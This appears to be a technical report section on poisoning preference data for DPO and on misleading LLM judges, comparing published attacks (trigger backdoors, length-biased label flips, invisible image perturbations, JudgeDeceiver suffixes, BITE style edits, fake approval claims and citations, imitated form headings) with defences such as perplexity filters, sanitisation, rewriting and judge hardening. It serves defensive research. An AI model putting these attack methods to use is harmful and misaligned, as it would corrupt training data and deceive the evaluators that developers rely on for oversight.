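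The trigger reduced the share of data that had to be poisoned much more than careful selection did. This fits the arithmetic, although a trigger is a feature of the prompt that activates the behaviour, whereas a supplier's style is a feature of the response and becomes the behaviour itself.

Careful selection also requires knowing which model the developer will train. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the top 0.5% of pairs selected for each model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% of these pairs in common, and Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. More training passes over the data and a lower $\beta$ made the attacks stronger, so a developer should estimate the damage with the settings planned for the real run.

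### Why one percentage can't predict the effect

The effect of a fixed share of poisoned data varies widely with the model and the target. In *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the attacker edited the chosen response in 3% of the Helpful and Harmless pairs to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a trigger to the prompt. The researchers trained 22 models with DPO and measured how much more often each mentioned the target when the trigger was present than a clean model did.

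| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Phi-2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 |

Larger models were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the average increase was 8 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. The ordinary question used in the main test raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, while a word that looked out of place raised them by 96.6. Training seems to pick up a feature more easily when it stands out from the rest of the prompt, which is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants the text to look normal.

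Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. They report that the logarithm of the mention rate rises in a straight line with the share, and conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their equations don't support that conclusion. For Phi-2 and Tesla they give

$$\ln F = 93.94\,r - 7.22$$

where $F$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoned share. (They don't specify the base of the logarithm, but the natural one agrees with most of their other results.) Each extra percentage point of poison then multiplies mentions by about 2.6, from a starting rate of 0.07%. Across their six equations, poisoning 0.1% of the data raises the mention rate by only 6% to 20% of its starting value, which was below 1% in every case. Growth of this kind is slow at first and steep later.

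The equations are also too inaccurate for forecasting. The equation for Qwen1.5-14B and Tesla predicts a mention rate of 6.5% with 3% poisoned data, whereas the main experiment found an increase of 64.8 points. To learn how a particular model will react, a developer has to train that model or at least a smaller version of it, though results from the smaller version may be misleading.

In their second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 5% of UltraFeedback, again with a trigger. They favoured pairs in which the two responses were close in overall quality but differed in one respect, such as helpfulness. Wording aimed at a judge is likely to flip similar pairs, because a judge needs the least persuasion to reverse a near-tie. With the trigger present, helpfulness scores from a separate reward model fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model being scored.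 For comparison, Llama-3-8B scored about 63 in a related test when the attack was not triggered. Honesty scores fell by between 0.2 and 12 points. Flipped near-ties can therefore have a strong effect on training if the flips all have something in common, though this attack also used a trigger.

### Flips that favour longer answers

Judges often reward length, a feature that needs no trigger. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* starts from RLHFPoison, a 2024 attack that reverses labels to make the trained model write longer answers. In the DPO experiments, the attacker reversed 5% of the labels. The researchers then used the equation for feature totals to look for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. The table shows how much longer the answers became than those of a model trained on the original labels.

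| Dataset and model | Longer by, with 5% of labels reversed | Reduction in flips | Longer by, with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13.4% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 29% | 10.6% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 25% | 8.2% | 37% |
| Helpful and Harmless, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30.4% | 27% |
| Helpful and Harmless, Llama 2 7B | 108% | 29.8% | 87% |
| Helpful and Harmless, Llama 2 13B | 163% | 20.0% | 127% |

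The second column is the most useful for estimating damage from a judge. When one label in twenty was wrong, always in favour of longer answers, answers grew to between 1.25 and more than 2.5 times their original length. The attacker added no trigger and changed no text. A judge that a supplier has swayed with verbose answers would make the same kind of error, though probably on different pairs.

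The saving in flips was moderate, and on the Helpful and Harmless data it came with a weaker effect. The saving depends on having many more pairs than features, because otherwise few sets of labels give the same totals. The researchers found no saving on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the models had about as many features as pairs, or more. The paper also gives lower bounds on the number of flips an attacker needs, but these assume that training reaches its exact optimum and that the attacker can shift each label's probability by any amount, which makes this attacker much stronger than one who writes text for a judge.

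### When the model learns a preference but doesn't act on it

A policy can learn to rank the attacker's response above the competing one and still rarely write anything like it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, mainly study supervised fine-tuning, where their poisoned data succeeded on 82% to 100% of test inputs. They also ran a small DPO test, published in October 2026. A tenth of the Helpful and Harmless pairs concerned AI. In those pairs, the chosen response took a negative view of AI, while the rejected one gave similar information without that view.

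| Measure | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs on which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| Answers to new prompts about AI that take a negative view | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |
| Helpfulness score against the original chosen responses | 39.4 → 40.4 | 58.2 → 76.5 |

Both models learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly, but it appeared in only 30% of one model's new answers and 7% of the other's. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because DPO rewards a difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen one can overtake the rejected one while a third answer remains more probable than either. Response length helps to explain this, because a log-probability gap of 8.5 (0.85 divided by a $\beta$ of 0.1) is only about 0.04 per token in a 200-token answer. The model may therefore rank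 two finished texts very differently while its choice of each next word hardly changes.

The test doesn't isolate this explanation. The first row uses training pairs and the second uses new prompts, so some of the drop could come from models memorising the training pairs without learning a general attitude. Comparing chosen and rejected responses on new prompts would show how much. The helpfulness gains also need careful interpretation, because the researchers compared each model with its pre-DPO version, not with a model trained on clean pairs. They also ran each test only once.

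PoisonBench shows that poisoned DPO data can change most of a model's triggered answers, so the low figures from Wu and colleagues do not guarantee safety. However, its triggers were exact phrases, whereas here the model had to recognise a topic. Auditors therefore need to measure the learned gap and the trained model's behaviour separately. A reward model with a gap of 0.85 for a style is clearly faulty even if a policy trained on the same labels rarely uses that style.

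### Damage without wrong labels

Counting label flips can also underestimate an attack. In *DPOison-VL*, the attacker alters images in ways people can't easily see and leaves every label correct. For example, a pair might show a green traffic light, with "green" as the chosen answer and "red" as the rejected one. The altered pixels give this pair nearly the same influence on the model's parameters as a pair that teaches the model to call a red light green.

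The researchers compared this with swapping the answers on ordinary images, using the same number of poisoned pairs and a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. The figures are the share of new, unaltered images on which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Task | Share poisoned | Altered images, correct labels | Ordinary images, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confuse two politicians | 2% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
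| Confuse car colours | 5% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Confuse traffic lights | 2% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

Random pixel changes had almost no effect, so the computed changes were responsible, and computing them requires the starting model's weights. The experiments show that a model can learn something false from a dataset even when every label passes a check. But they alter images, not wording, so they aren't evidence that an author could do the same with ordinary prose. The swapped-label results fit the argument about shared features, because 2% of the data was enough when every wrong label concerned the same two objects.

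### From these experiments to an attack on a judge

Most of these attackers could decide things that a person writing for a judge can't.

| Attack | What the attacker writes or changes | What decides the label | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole new pairs | The attacker | 1% and 4.6% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels, sometimes with a trigger in the prompt | The attacker | 0.1% to 5% with a trigger, up to 50% without |
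| Fu and colleagues | Chosen responses or labels, with a trigger in the prompt | The attacker | 3% and 5% in the main tests |
| *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* | Labels | The attacker | 5% or less |
| *DPOison-VL* | Images | The correct answer | 2% to 5% in the main tests |
| Wu and colleagues | Both responses in pairs about one topic | The attacker | 10% |
| Wording aimed at a judge | The supplier's own responses | The judge's mistakes | Depends on the flip rate |

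An attacker who sets labels directly can reverse the ones a clean model learns most firmly, a method Pathmanathan and colleagues found very effective. Those labels are probably on pairs with an obvious difference between the responses, where a judge is hardest to mislead. Wording changes a judge's choice mainly when the responses are nearly tied, so each flip may do less harm than one chosen for its influence. But a judge attack has an advantage over randomly placed flips. The wording that causes a flip also appears in the response the judge wrongly prefers, so the wrong labels share a feature without the attacker having to arrange it.

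None of these experiments covers the whole process, from reworded responses through an LLM judge's labels to a trained model. Ding and colleagues came closest with their DPO runs, but they changed the judge's rubric, not the responses. Zhao and colleagues saw a policy collapse as it exploited a misled judge, but they used the judge's verdicts directly as rewards instead of building a preference dataset. The estimate for the 60,000 pairs is therefore an inference that combines a measured flip rate, a formula for how reward models learn, and experiments whose labels came from other sources.

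Some parts of that inference are more secure than others. The number of wrong labels follows from the flip rate, provided the developer measured it on pairs like those in the dataset. The gap of 0.85 is reasonable for a reward model that can detect the style, though the exact value will change once the reward also depends on the quality of the responses. How often the policy will use the style is almost unknown, because the DPO results range from under 1 percentage point to more than 90, even on the same dataset with the same share of poison.

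A developer could narrow that range with a trial on a few thousand pairs and a small model. It needs four versions of the dataset:

| Supplier's responses | Labels |
|---|---|
| Original | The judge's verdicts |
| Reworded | The judge's new verdicts |
| Reworded | The judge's verdicts on the original responses |
| Original | The judge's verdicts, with as many random flips as the rewording caused |

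The second and third versions contain the same text, so comparing them isolates the effect of the changed labels. Comparing the first with the fourth shows the effect of an equal number of scattered errors. The developer should train on each version several times, then measure the difference in reward between responses with and without the style, and count how often the policy uses the style on new prompts.

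## Screening text before it is judged: perplexity filters and other detectors

A developer who expects misleading text among the candidate responses can try to remove it before the judge reads it. Checking the judge's output afterwards is less promising because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a misled judge still names one of the candidates, so its output looks normal. In other applications, a model hijacked by hidden instructions often produces output that no longer fits the task, which reveals the attack.

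The most common screen measures how predictable a response's text is. It catches some kinds of gibberish but usually misses wording that reads as ordinary, because that wording is predictable.

### How a perplexity filter works

A language model reads text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. For an answer $A$ of $N$ tokens, $a_1$ to $a_N$, following a prompt $X$, the perplexity is

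$$\mathrm{PPL}(A \mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(a_t \mid X, a_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(a_t \mid X, a_{<t})$ is the probability of token $a_t$ given the prompt and the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's cost, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3 nats, and one with a probability of six in a million costs 12. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cost. A perplexity of 10 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

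A perplexity filter flags every answer whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer computes the perplexity of a sample of honest answers and picks a value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed. That share is the intended rate of false alarms, or honest answers that the filter flags. Perplexity varies with the kind of text and the model that computes it, so the developer has to set a new threshold for each dataset.

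A windowed filter splits the answer into short stretches, often of ten tokens, and flags the whole answer if any stretch exceeds the threshold. The difference matters when the added text is short. In this example, each token of the original answer costs 2.3 nats:

| Answer | Average cost per token | Perplexity of the whole answer | Highest perplexity in a ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary tokens | 2.30 nats | 10.0 | 10 |
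| The same, plus ten gibberish tokens at 12 nats | 2.61 nats | 13.6 | About 163,000 |
| The same, plus ten fluent tokens at 2 nats | 2.29 nats | 9.9 | 10 |

Averaging perplexity over the whole answer hides the gibberish, because 300 ordinary tokens outweigh ten strange ones, and the perplexities of unmanipulated answers can easily differ by more than the gap between 10 and 13.6. Measuring perplexity within a window reveals the gibberish, but neither method flags the fluent phrase, which makes the answer slightly more predictable.

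Windows also have weaknesses. If three tokens of gibberish have a perplexity of a million by themselves, a ten-token window that also includes seven ordinary tokens has a perplexity of about 316. A rare name or a formula might push a window of an honest answer that high. A 300-token answer also has 30 separate windows, and a single high one is enough to flag it. To flag only 1% of honest answers, the filter can flag only about one in 3,000 windows from these answers, assuming the windows are independent, so it needs a much higher threshold than it would if it tested one window per answer.

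### Phrases that a model would write anyway

Li and colleagues compared the perplexity of three sets of strings that make judges accept wrong answers. The first came from their search for strings a model would be likely to write, the second was the ten phrases from Zhao and colleagues, and they computed the third from a model's gradients. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to compute perplexity over only the string's tokens, given the question and a short cue that introduced the solution.

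For each question, the researchers reported the perplexity of the most predictable string in each set. It was between 1 and 100 for the two sets of phrases, and between 1 million and 100 million for the gradient-made strings. Set size can't explain this gap. A larger set is more likely to contain a predictable string, but the set of only ten phrases also scored low.

The comparison probably makes gradient-made text look easier to detect than it has to be. The strings were three tokens long, the search started from random punctuation, and the method did not reward predictable text. An attacker who expects a filter can add such a reward.

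Li and colleagues didn't run a filter in this comparison, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. A threshold low enough to catch a phrase with a perplexity of 10 would also flag a lot of legitimate prose. If the phrase is the entire answer, a minimum length is a much simpler check for questions that need more than a word or two.

### Filters against JudgeDeceiver

JudgeDeceiver penalises high perplexity as it searches for text to add to an answer. Shi and colleagues tested both kinds of perplexity filter against it. From each of two benchmarks, MT-Bench and LLMBar, they took 500 clean answers and ten manipulated ones, each with 20 added tokens. They set each threshold using 100 clean answers, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The judge under attack apparently computed the perplexity over the question and answer together. The windowed filter used windows of ten tokens. The table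 shows the share of manipulated answers that each filter missed.

| Judge | MT-Bench, whole text | MT-Bench, windows | LLMBar, whole text | LLMBar, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 70% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

Each figure comes from ten answers, so a measured 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The totals are more informative. The whole-text filter missed 52 of 80 manipulated answers, and the windowed filter missed 55.

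Measuring perplexity in windows did no better here, unlike in the worked example. JudgeDeceiver's text is evidently much more predictable than tokens at 12 nats, and Shi and colleagues report that the perplexities of manipulated and clean answers overlapped substantially. The filters caught only about a third of the manipulated answers in these tests, although Alazraki and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver as detectable "in large part" by perplexity.

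The paper's false-alarm rates for Mistral-7B also show that a threshold set from 100 answers is unreliable. The whole-text filter was meant to flag at most 1% of clean answers, but it flagged 3.4% of those from MT-Bench (17 of 500) and none from LLMBar. The windowed filter flagged none from MT-Bench and 0.4% from LLMBar. With 100 answers, a 1% threshold depends on the one or two with the highest perplexity. A developer with a large dataset can set the threshold from several thousand answers.

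Shi and colleagues tried another screen, called known-answer detection, which tests whether a response can divert a model from its instructions. A model receives an instruction to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text that follows, and the response comes next. If the model doesn't repeat the phrase, the screen flags the response. With Mistral-7B this raised no false alarms, but it missed nine of the ten manipulated answers from MT-Bench and all ten from LLMBar. (The paper's text gives the two results the other way round from its table.)

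This is probably because JudgeDeceiver computes text to change which answer a judge picks, and a model asked to repeat a phrase has no answers to choose between. Benign wording should be even harder to catch this way because it contains nothing meant to divert the model.

### What people notice and filters miss

Alazraki and colleagues tested a windowed filter and human readers on the same kinds of manipulation, using Command R7B's answers to MT-Bench questions. The filter moved a ten-token window along each answer one step at a time. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 5% of the model's untouched answers.

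The human test used seven people with expertise in the field, who were told about the possible attacks. There were 175 answers, 25 from each of seven conditions, and each person labelled a separate batch of 25 as attacked or not.

In the "refinement" attack, the judge reads the original answer, a request to polish it, and the polished version. The "universal phrase" is a fixed string that earlier researchers built one word at a time, always adding the word that most increased a judge's scores.

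| Manipulation | Average gain in score | Flagged by the filter | Flagged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | At most 5% | 16% |
| Longer answer | 0.02 | 9% | 48% |
| Claimed approval | 0.03 | 7% | 100% |
| Invented citation | 0.11 | 12% | 92% |
| Refinement | 0.32 | 34% | 88% |
| Universal phrase | 0.12 | 96% | 92% |
| Tuned preamble | 0.64 | 10% | 20% |

The filter worked very well on the universal phrase. The phrase's makers chose each word for its effect on the score, without requiring the words to form a sentence, so each one is hard to predict from the words before it. A perplexity filter is a reasonable defence against text like this, but the phrase raised the average score by only 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

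People caught almost every false claim of approval and invented citation, but the filter flagged answers containing them only slightly more often than untouched answers. These additions are fluent and formulaic, so they are easy to spot for a reader who knows the formula, but someone who didn't know what to look for would probably do worse. A developer could write a simple program to search for claims about how other people rated an answer, and check citations against a library catalogue.

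Neither method did much against the tuned preambles, which produced the largest gain. These answers contain no added passage for a reader or a filter to find. People flagged 20% of them and 16% of the untouched answers, a difference of one answer in 25. That sample is too small to show that people can't tell the two apart, but any difference is unlikely to be large.

### Looking for instructions and reading the judge's reasons

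A language model can screen text for signs of manipulation that perplexity doesn't measure. Yang and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, proposed by OpenAI. It flagged 100% of the answers containing prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text for the judge to follow) and 0% of the answers that BITE had edited.

The paper doesn't give the number of answers or the false-alarm rate, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. The result doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that BITE's edits are indistinguishable from benign text, because the detector may respond only to instructions, which BITE's edits don't contain. A detector that looks for BITE's invented books and claims of approval might catch more of them. A detector for hidden instructions is still worth running, because attackers can write such instructions with little effort.

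Another approach is to check the explanations that many judges write with their verdicts, which might focus on style if style swayed the judge. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each explanation's focus on style from 1 to 5, and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a detection.

| Answers | AlpacaEval, flagged | Arena-Hard, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80.8% | 6.4% |
| Edited by BITE | 79.5% | 2.8% |

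On both benchmarks, this screen flagged edited answers slightly less often than unedited ones, so it is useless for finding them. With the same rating scale and cut-off, it flagged four-fifths of the unedited answers on one benchmark and about a sixteenth on the other, so the ratings seem to depend mainly on the kind of question. A judge's explanation is also generated text, and it may leave out whatever changed the score.

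### Correcting the score for style

A developer can try to subtract the effect of style from the scores of suspicious answers instead of discarding them. In this method, called style correction, the developer first fits a regression that predicts the judge's score from features such as length, headings and bold type. The developer then subtracts the predicted contribution of those features from each answer's score, hoping that the remainder reflects substance.

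Yang and colleagues tested a linear version and a non-linear one. The linear version assumes that each extra heading or token changes the score by a fixed amount. The non-linear version, a kernel regression on all 18 of their style features, allows for effects that change in size or depend on other features, such as headings that help only in long answers. The table shows how far BITE's answers scored above the original ones. Single-answer scores run from 1 to 9, while pairwise verdicts run from −1 to 1 on AlpacaEval and from −2 to 2 on Arena-Hard.

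| Test | BITE's lead, uncorrected | After linear correction | After non-linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, single answers | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Arena-Hard, single answers | 2.41 | 2.19 | 2.17 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.51 |

The correction removed about a tenth of BITE's lead in the best case and almost none of it in the others, so BITE's answers would keep nearly all of their advantage if a developer ranked answers by corrected scores.

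Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that BITE exploits biases too subtle for simple features to capture. However, their own regression on changes in score found that length and italics raised scores from all five judges, so simple features must explain some of the effect. The correction may miss some of that effect because it uses a different kind of regression. The earlier regression compared versions of the same answer, which cancels out differences between questions, whereas the correction predicts the raw score from style alone. If hard questions tend to get long answers and low scores, the correction will underestimate how much length raises the judge's score and will be too small. A regression fitted to edited and unedited versions of the same answers might remove more of BITE's lead, but not the part that comes from chance when BITE keeps the highest of 25 scores.

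### Removing special tokens

Special tokens, such as the markers that separate speakers in a chat, are easier to deal with because candidate responses rarely need them. A program can sanitise a response by deleting these tokens and standardising the spacing before it inserts the response into the judge's prompt.

Li and colleagues found false-positive rates of 1.4% for Omni-Judge and 94.5% for Qwen3-30B after dropping such strings from the test set. These rates don't measure sanitisation, which would clean the strings and show the judge what was left. The researchers also dropped every string that contained ordinary words such as "answer", "assistant", "yes" or "no", which a real filter couldn't do without damaging honest responses. The 1.4% is therefore an optimistic estimate of what sanitisation could do for Omni-Judge.

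Li and colleagues tested actual cleaning on only one judge, Qwen3-30B. They stripped the special tokens, standardised the spacing and ran the judge again. Its false-positive rate was 96% before cleaning and 97% after, a difference they attribute to chance. Cleaning does not remove the ordinary phrases that Qwen3-30B accepts.

Sanitisation is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort and completely blocks one route of attack if the program recognises every marker the judge uses. Developers should sanitise the stored response as well as the judge's copy. Otherwise a response could win with its markers removed but enter the dataset with them intact, and the policy would learn to write them.

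### The cost of false alarms

If manipulated answers are rare, most of the answers a filter flags will be honest. Let $m$ be the share of answers that someone manipulated, $d$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of flagged answers that are really manipulated is

$$\frac{m\,d}{m\,d + (1-m)\,f}$$

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers are manipulated, and the developer uses the windowed filter from Alazraki and colleagues with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

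| Outcome | If the attacker used the universal phrase | If the attacker used tuned preambles |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated answers flagged | 960 | 100 |
| Honest answers flagged | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Share of flagged answers that are manipulated | 16% | 2% |
| Manipulated answers missed | 40 | 900 |

A reviewer has to read about six flagged answers to find one manipulated with the universal phrase, which is tedious but practical. Finding one manipulated with a preamble takes about 50, compared with 100 if the reviewer picks answers at random, and nine-tenths of the answers with preambles are never flagged. The reviewer would also struggle to recognise these answers, since people in the study could hardly tell them from untouched ones.

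Discarding flagged answers without reading them avoids that labour but loses a lot of data. If the flags are independent, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate removes nearly one honest preference pair in ten, because each pair contains two answers. In a pipeline such as LLM-jp-4's, where the model answers each prompt four times, the same filter would remove at least one honest answer from about 19% of prompts.

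A perplexity filter would probably discard some kinds of legitimate text more than others. Code, poetry, unusual names and languages that were rare in the scoring model's training data tend to have high perplexity. A developer who filtered a Cantonese dataset using a mostly English model could lose much of the most authentic Cantonese. Separate thresholds for each language and type of text would help. Perplexity is also less stable for short texts because it is averaged over fewer tokens. Shi and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a classifier on both perplexity and length to reduce false alarms.

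A weak filter is more useful for counting flags per supplier than for judging individual answers. If a supplier contributes 6,000 honest answers, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 300, give or take 35. If tuned preambles shaped all of them and the filter flags 10%, the count rises to about 600. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, even though no single flag is reliable. The 10% comes from a benchmark of only 160 questions, so the real excess could be smaller, and an honest supplier with an unusual style could also produce a high count. A high count therefore justifies testing how that supplier's wording affects the judge, but doesn't justify deleting its answers.

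## Making the judge harder to sway

Filters miss most ordinary wording, so some of it will reach the judge. A developer can change what the judge reads, for example by rewriting the answers first or varying the instructions, or can harden the judge by training it on examples that mislead it. Hardening requires the judge's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning, so it is easier with an open judge, such as LLM-jp-4's judge, gpt-oss-120b, than with a closed one. Researchers have tested rewriting as a defense against style edits and hardening as a defense against empty phrases, so their results don't show which works better.

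### Rewriting every answer in a plain style

Yang and colleagues had a language model remove stylistic elements from both the original answers and those edited by BITE, their style attack, before the judge saw them.

| Test and scale | Original | Original, rewritten | BITE's version | BITE's version, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, single answers (1 to 9) | 6.35 | 6.29 | 8.55 | 6.67 |
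| AlpacaEval, pairwise (−1 to 1) | −0.83 | −0.95 | 0.27 | −0.92 |
| Arena-Hard, single answers (1 to 9) | 6.09 | 5.45 | 8.50 | 5.51 |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise (−2 to 2) | −1.00 | −1.14 | 0.55 | −1.07 |

Rewriting cut BITE's lead on single answers from 2.20 points to 0.38 on AlpacaEval, and from 2.41 to 0.06 on Arena-Hard. Style correction by regression had barely reduced that lead. The pairwise leads also almost disappeared, but on AlpacaEval both rewritten versions scored close to the minimum of −1, so there was little room for a difference.

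The repair was less complete than the averages suggest. On AlpacaEval, scores for the rewritten originals had a standard deviation of 2.63, compared with 0.92 for BITE's rewritten answers. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 2.84 and 1.14. BITE's answers still had fewer very low and very high scores after rewriting, so rewriting doesn't seem to have restored the gap between good and bad answers that the edits had narrowed.

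Some of the fall may also be unrelated to style. BITE keeps the highest of 25 scores, so judging the same text again would probably lower the average even without a rewrite, and the paper doesn't include that comparison. BITE chose its edits by querying a judge that read the answers directly, so an attacker who could query the rewriter and the judge together might find edits that still work after the rewrite.

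The main drawback of rewriting is that it can remove things a reader would value. The originals lost 0.64 points on Arena-Hard, perhaps because headings and lists make long technical answers easier to follow. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no true score to compare with, so this drop doesn't prove that the judge got worse. They also warn about the computation rewriting requires, and say that rewriting every input is inappropriate for data curation.

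That last warning seems too strong for preference data, because the developer can show the judge a plainly worded copy of each answer and store the original. The label then depends less on style, and the policy still trains on normally written text. The labels will carry little information about layout or tone, so a developer who wants to teach either has to score it separately. The rewriter can also make mistakes, such as correcting an error in the weaker answer or dropping a useful detail from the stronger one. Reading a few hundred originals beside their rewrites would show how often this happens.

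For 60,000 preference pairs, the developer needs 120,000 rewrites, each about as long as the answer it replaces. A verdict can be a single word, so rewriting may take more compute than judging.

### Varying the instructions and swapping the order

In another test, Yang and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of the judge's instructions, and the judge used one at random each time it scored an answer. BITE's average gain fell 43%, from 3.11 points to 1.77. Varying the instructions this way requires no extra calls to the judge.

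BITE learns by comparing scores from one attempt to the next, and changing the judge's instructions adds noise to that comparison. The defence may therefore work mainly by giving the attacker worse feedback. If so, it would do little against a supplier who polishes every answer once and never queries the judge.

When the judge scores answers one at a time, the developer should use the same paraphrase of the rubric for every answer to a given prompt. Otherwise, a difference between two scores could come from the instructions instead of the answers. The developer should also check each paraphrase separately on the data it will be used to label, because Ding and colleagues found that small changes to a rubric can shift many verdicts.

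Swapping the order of the answers, the usual remedy for position bias, doubles the number of verdicts but does little to protect against wording. BITE's success rates of 65% to 79% in pairwise tests already come from results averaged over both orders.

### Reference answers, reasoning and structured verdicts

Many of the judges tested by Zhao and colleagues accepted a blank space or a generic opening phrase, even though they always had a correct answer to compare against. The researchers tried two changes to the judge's procedure. In one, they removed the question, leaving the judge with only the response and the reference answer. In the other, the judge reasoned step by step before its verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts. The table gives the average false-positive rate over their ten phrases for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

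| Questions | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and vote | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
| MATH (school mathematics) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
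| Multi-subject (general knowledge) | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-domain) | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% |

Removing the question helped in every case, and on mathematics it nearly solved the problem. This may be because a judge that can see the question can supply the missing solution itself. Li and colleagues saw something like this in General-Verifier, a specialised judge that writes out its reasoning. When a response stopped before giving an answer, General-Verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response.

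This remedy works only for the part of a dataset where a reference answer is enough to judge a response. Nobody can tell which of two condolence letters is better without knowing what the user asked for, and Zhao and colleagues caution that general reasoning often requires the question.

Reasoning and voting had no consistent effect. Together they lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The test introduced both at once, so either could have caused the smaller judge's increase. A developer who wants the judge to reason first should measure the effect on that judge, especially since five long replies take far more compute than a single short reply.

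A structured verdict makes the judge fill in fixed fields instead of replying freely. Li and colleagues suggested structured formats as a defence but did not test them. They did find that an input can mislead the judge when it doesn't clearly separate the answer from the form around it. Text that imitated the headings of General-Verifier's form led it to accept wrong responses to 32 of 100 MATH problems, but only 1 of 100 GSM8K problems. A program that already strips special tokens from responses could also remove these headings, but no one has measured how many wrong verdicts that would prevent.

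### Training a judge to reject empty answers

To harden a judge, a developer collects responses that mislead it, labels them as wrong, and mixes them with correct answers and ordinary mistakes. The developer fine-tunes the judge on this mixture, then tests it on kinds of misleading responses left out of training. The judge could learn to reject everything if the mixture had no correct answers, or to reject only answers with suspicious phrases if it had no ordinary mistakes.

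Zhao and colleagues began with 160,000 examples from earlier work, each consisting of a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They had GPT-4o-mini write new step-by-step solutions to the questions in 20,000 randomly chosen examples. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually announces the approach without solving anything, and labelled it as an incorrect response. None of these sentences matched any of the ten phrases in their test. They then added the new examples to the original set, fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on all 180,000, and called the resulting models Master-RM.

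Qwen2.5-RLVR, an earlier judge, was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Master-RM and on the same 160,000 examples, but without the 20,000 first sentences. Comparing the two judges shows what the extra sentences added.

| Judge | Training | Average FPR | Highest FPR | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
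| Master-RM, 7B | The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM, 32B | The same 180,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the judging task, which lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The first sentences removed most of what was left, and agreement with people hardly changed. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges that check answers, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5%, but on a harder version it rose from 82.5% to 84.4%. The ordinary verdicts came from a judge that accepted the empty phrases two-thirds of the time, so a judge trained on another model's verdicts doesn't necessarily inherit that model's weaknesses.

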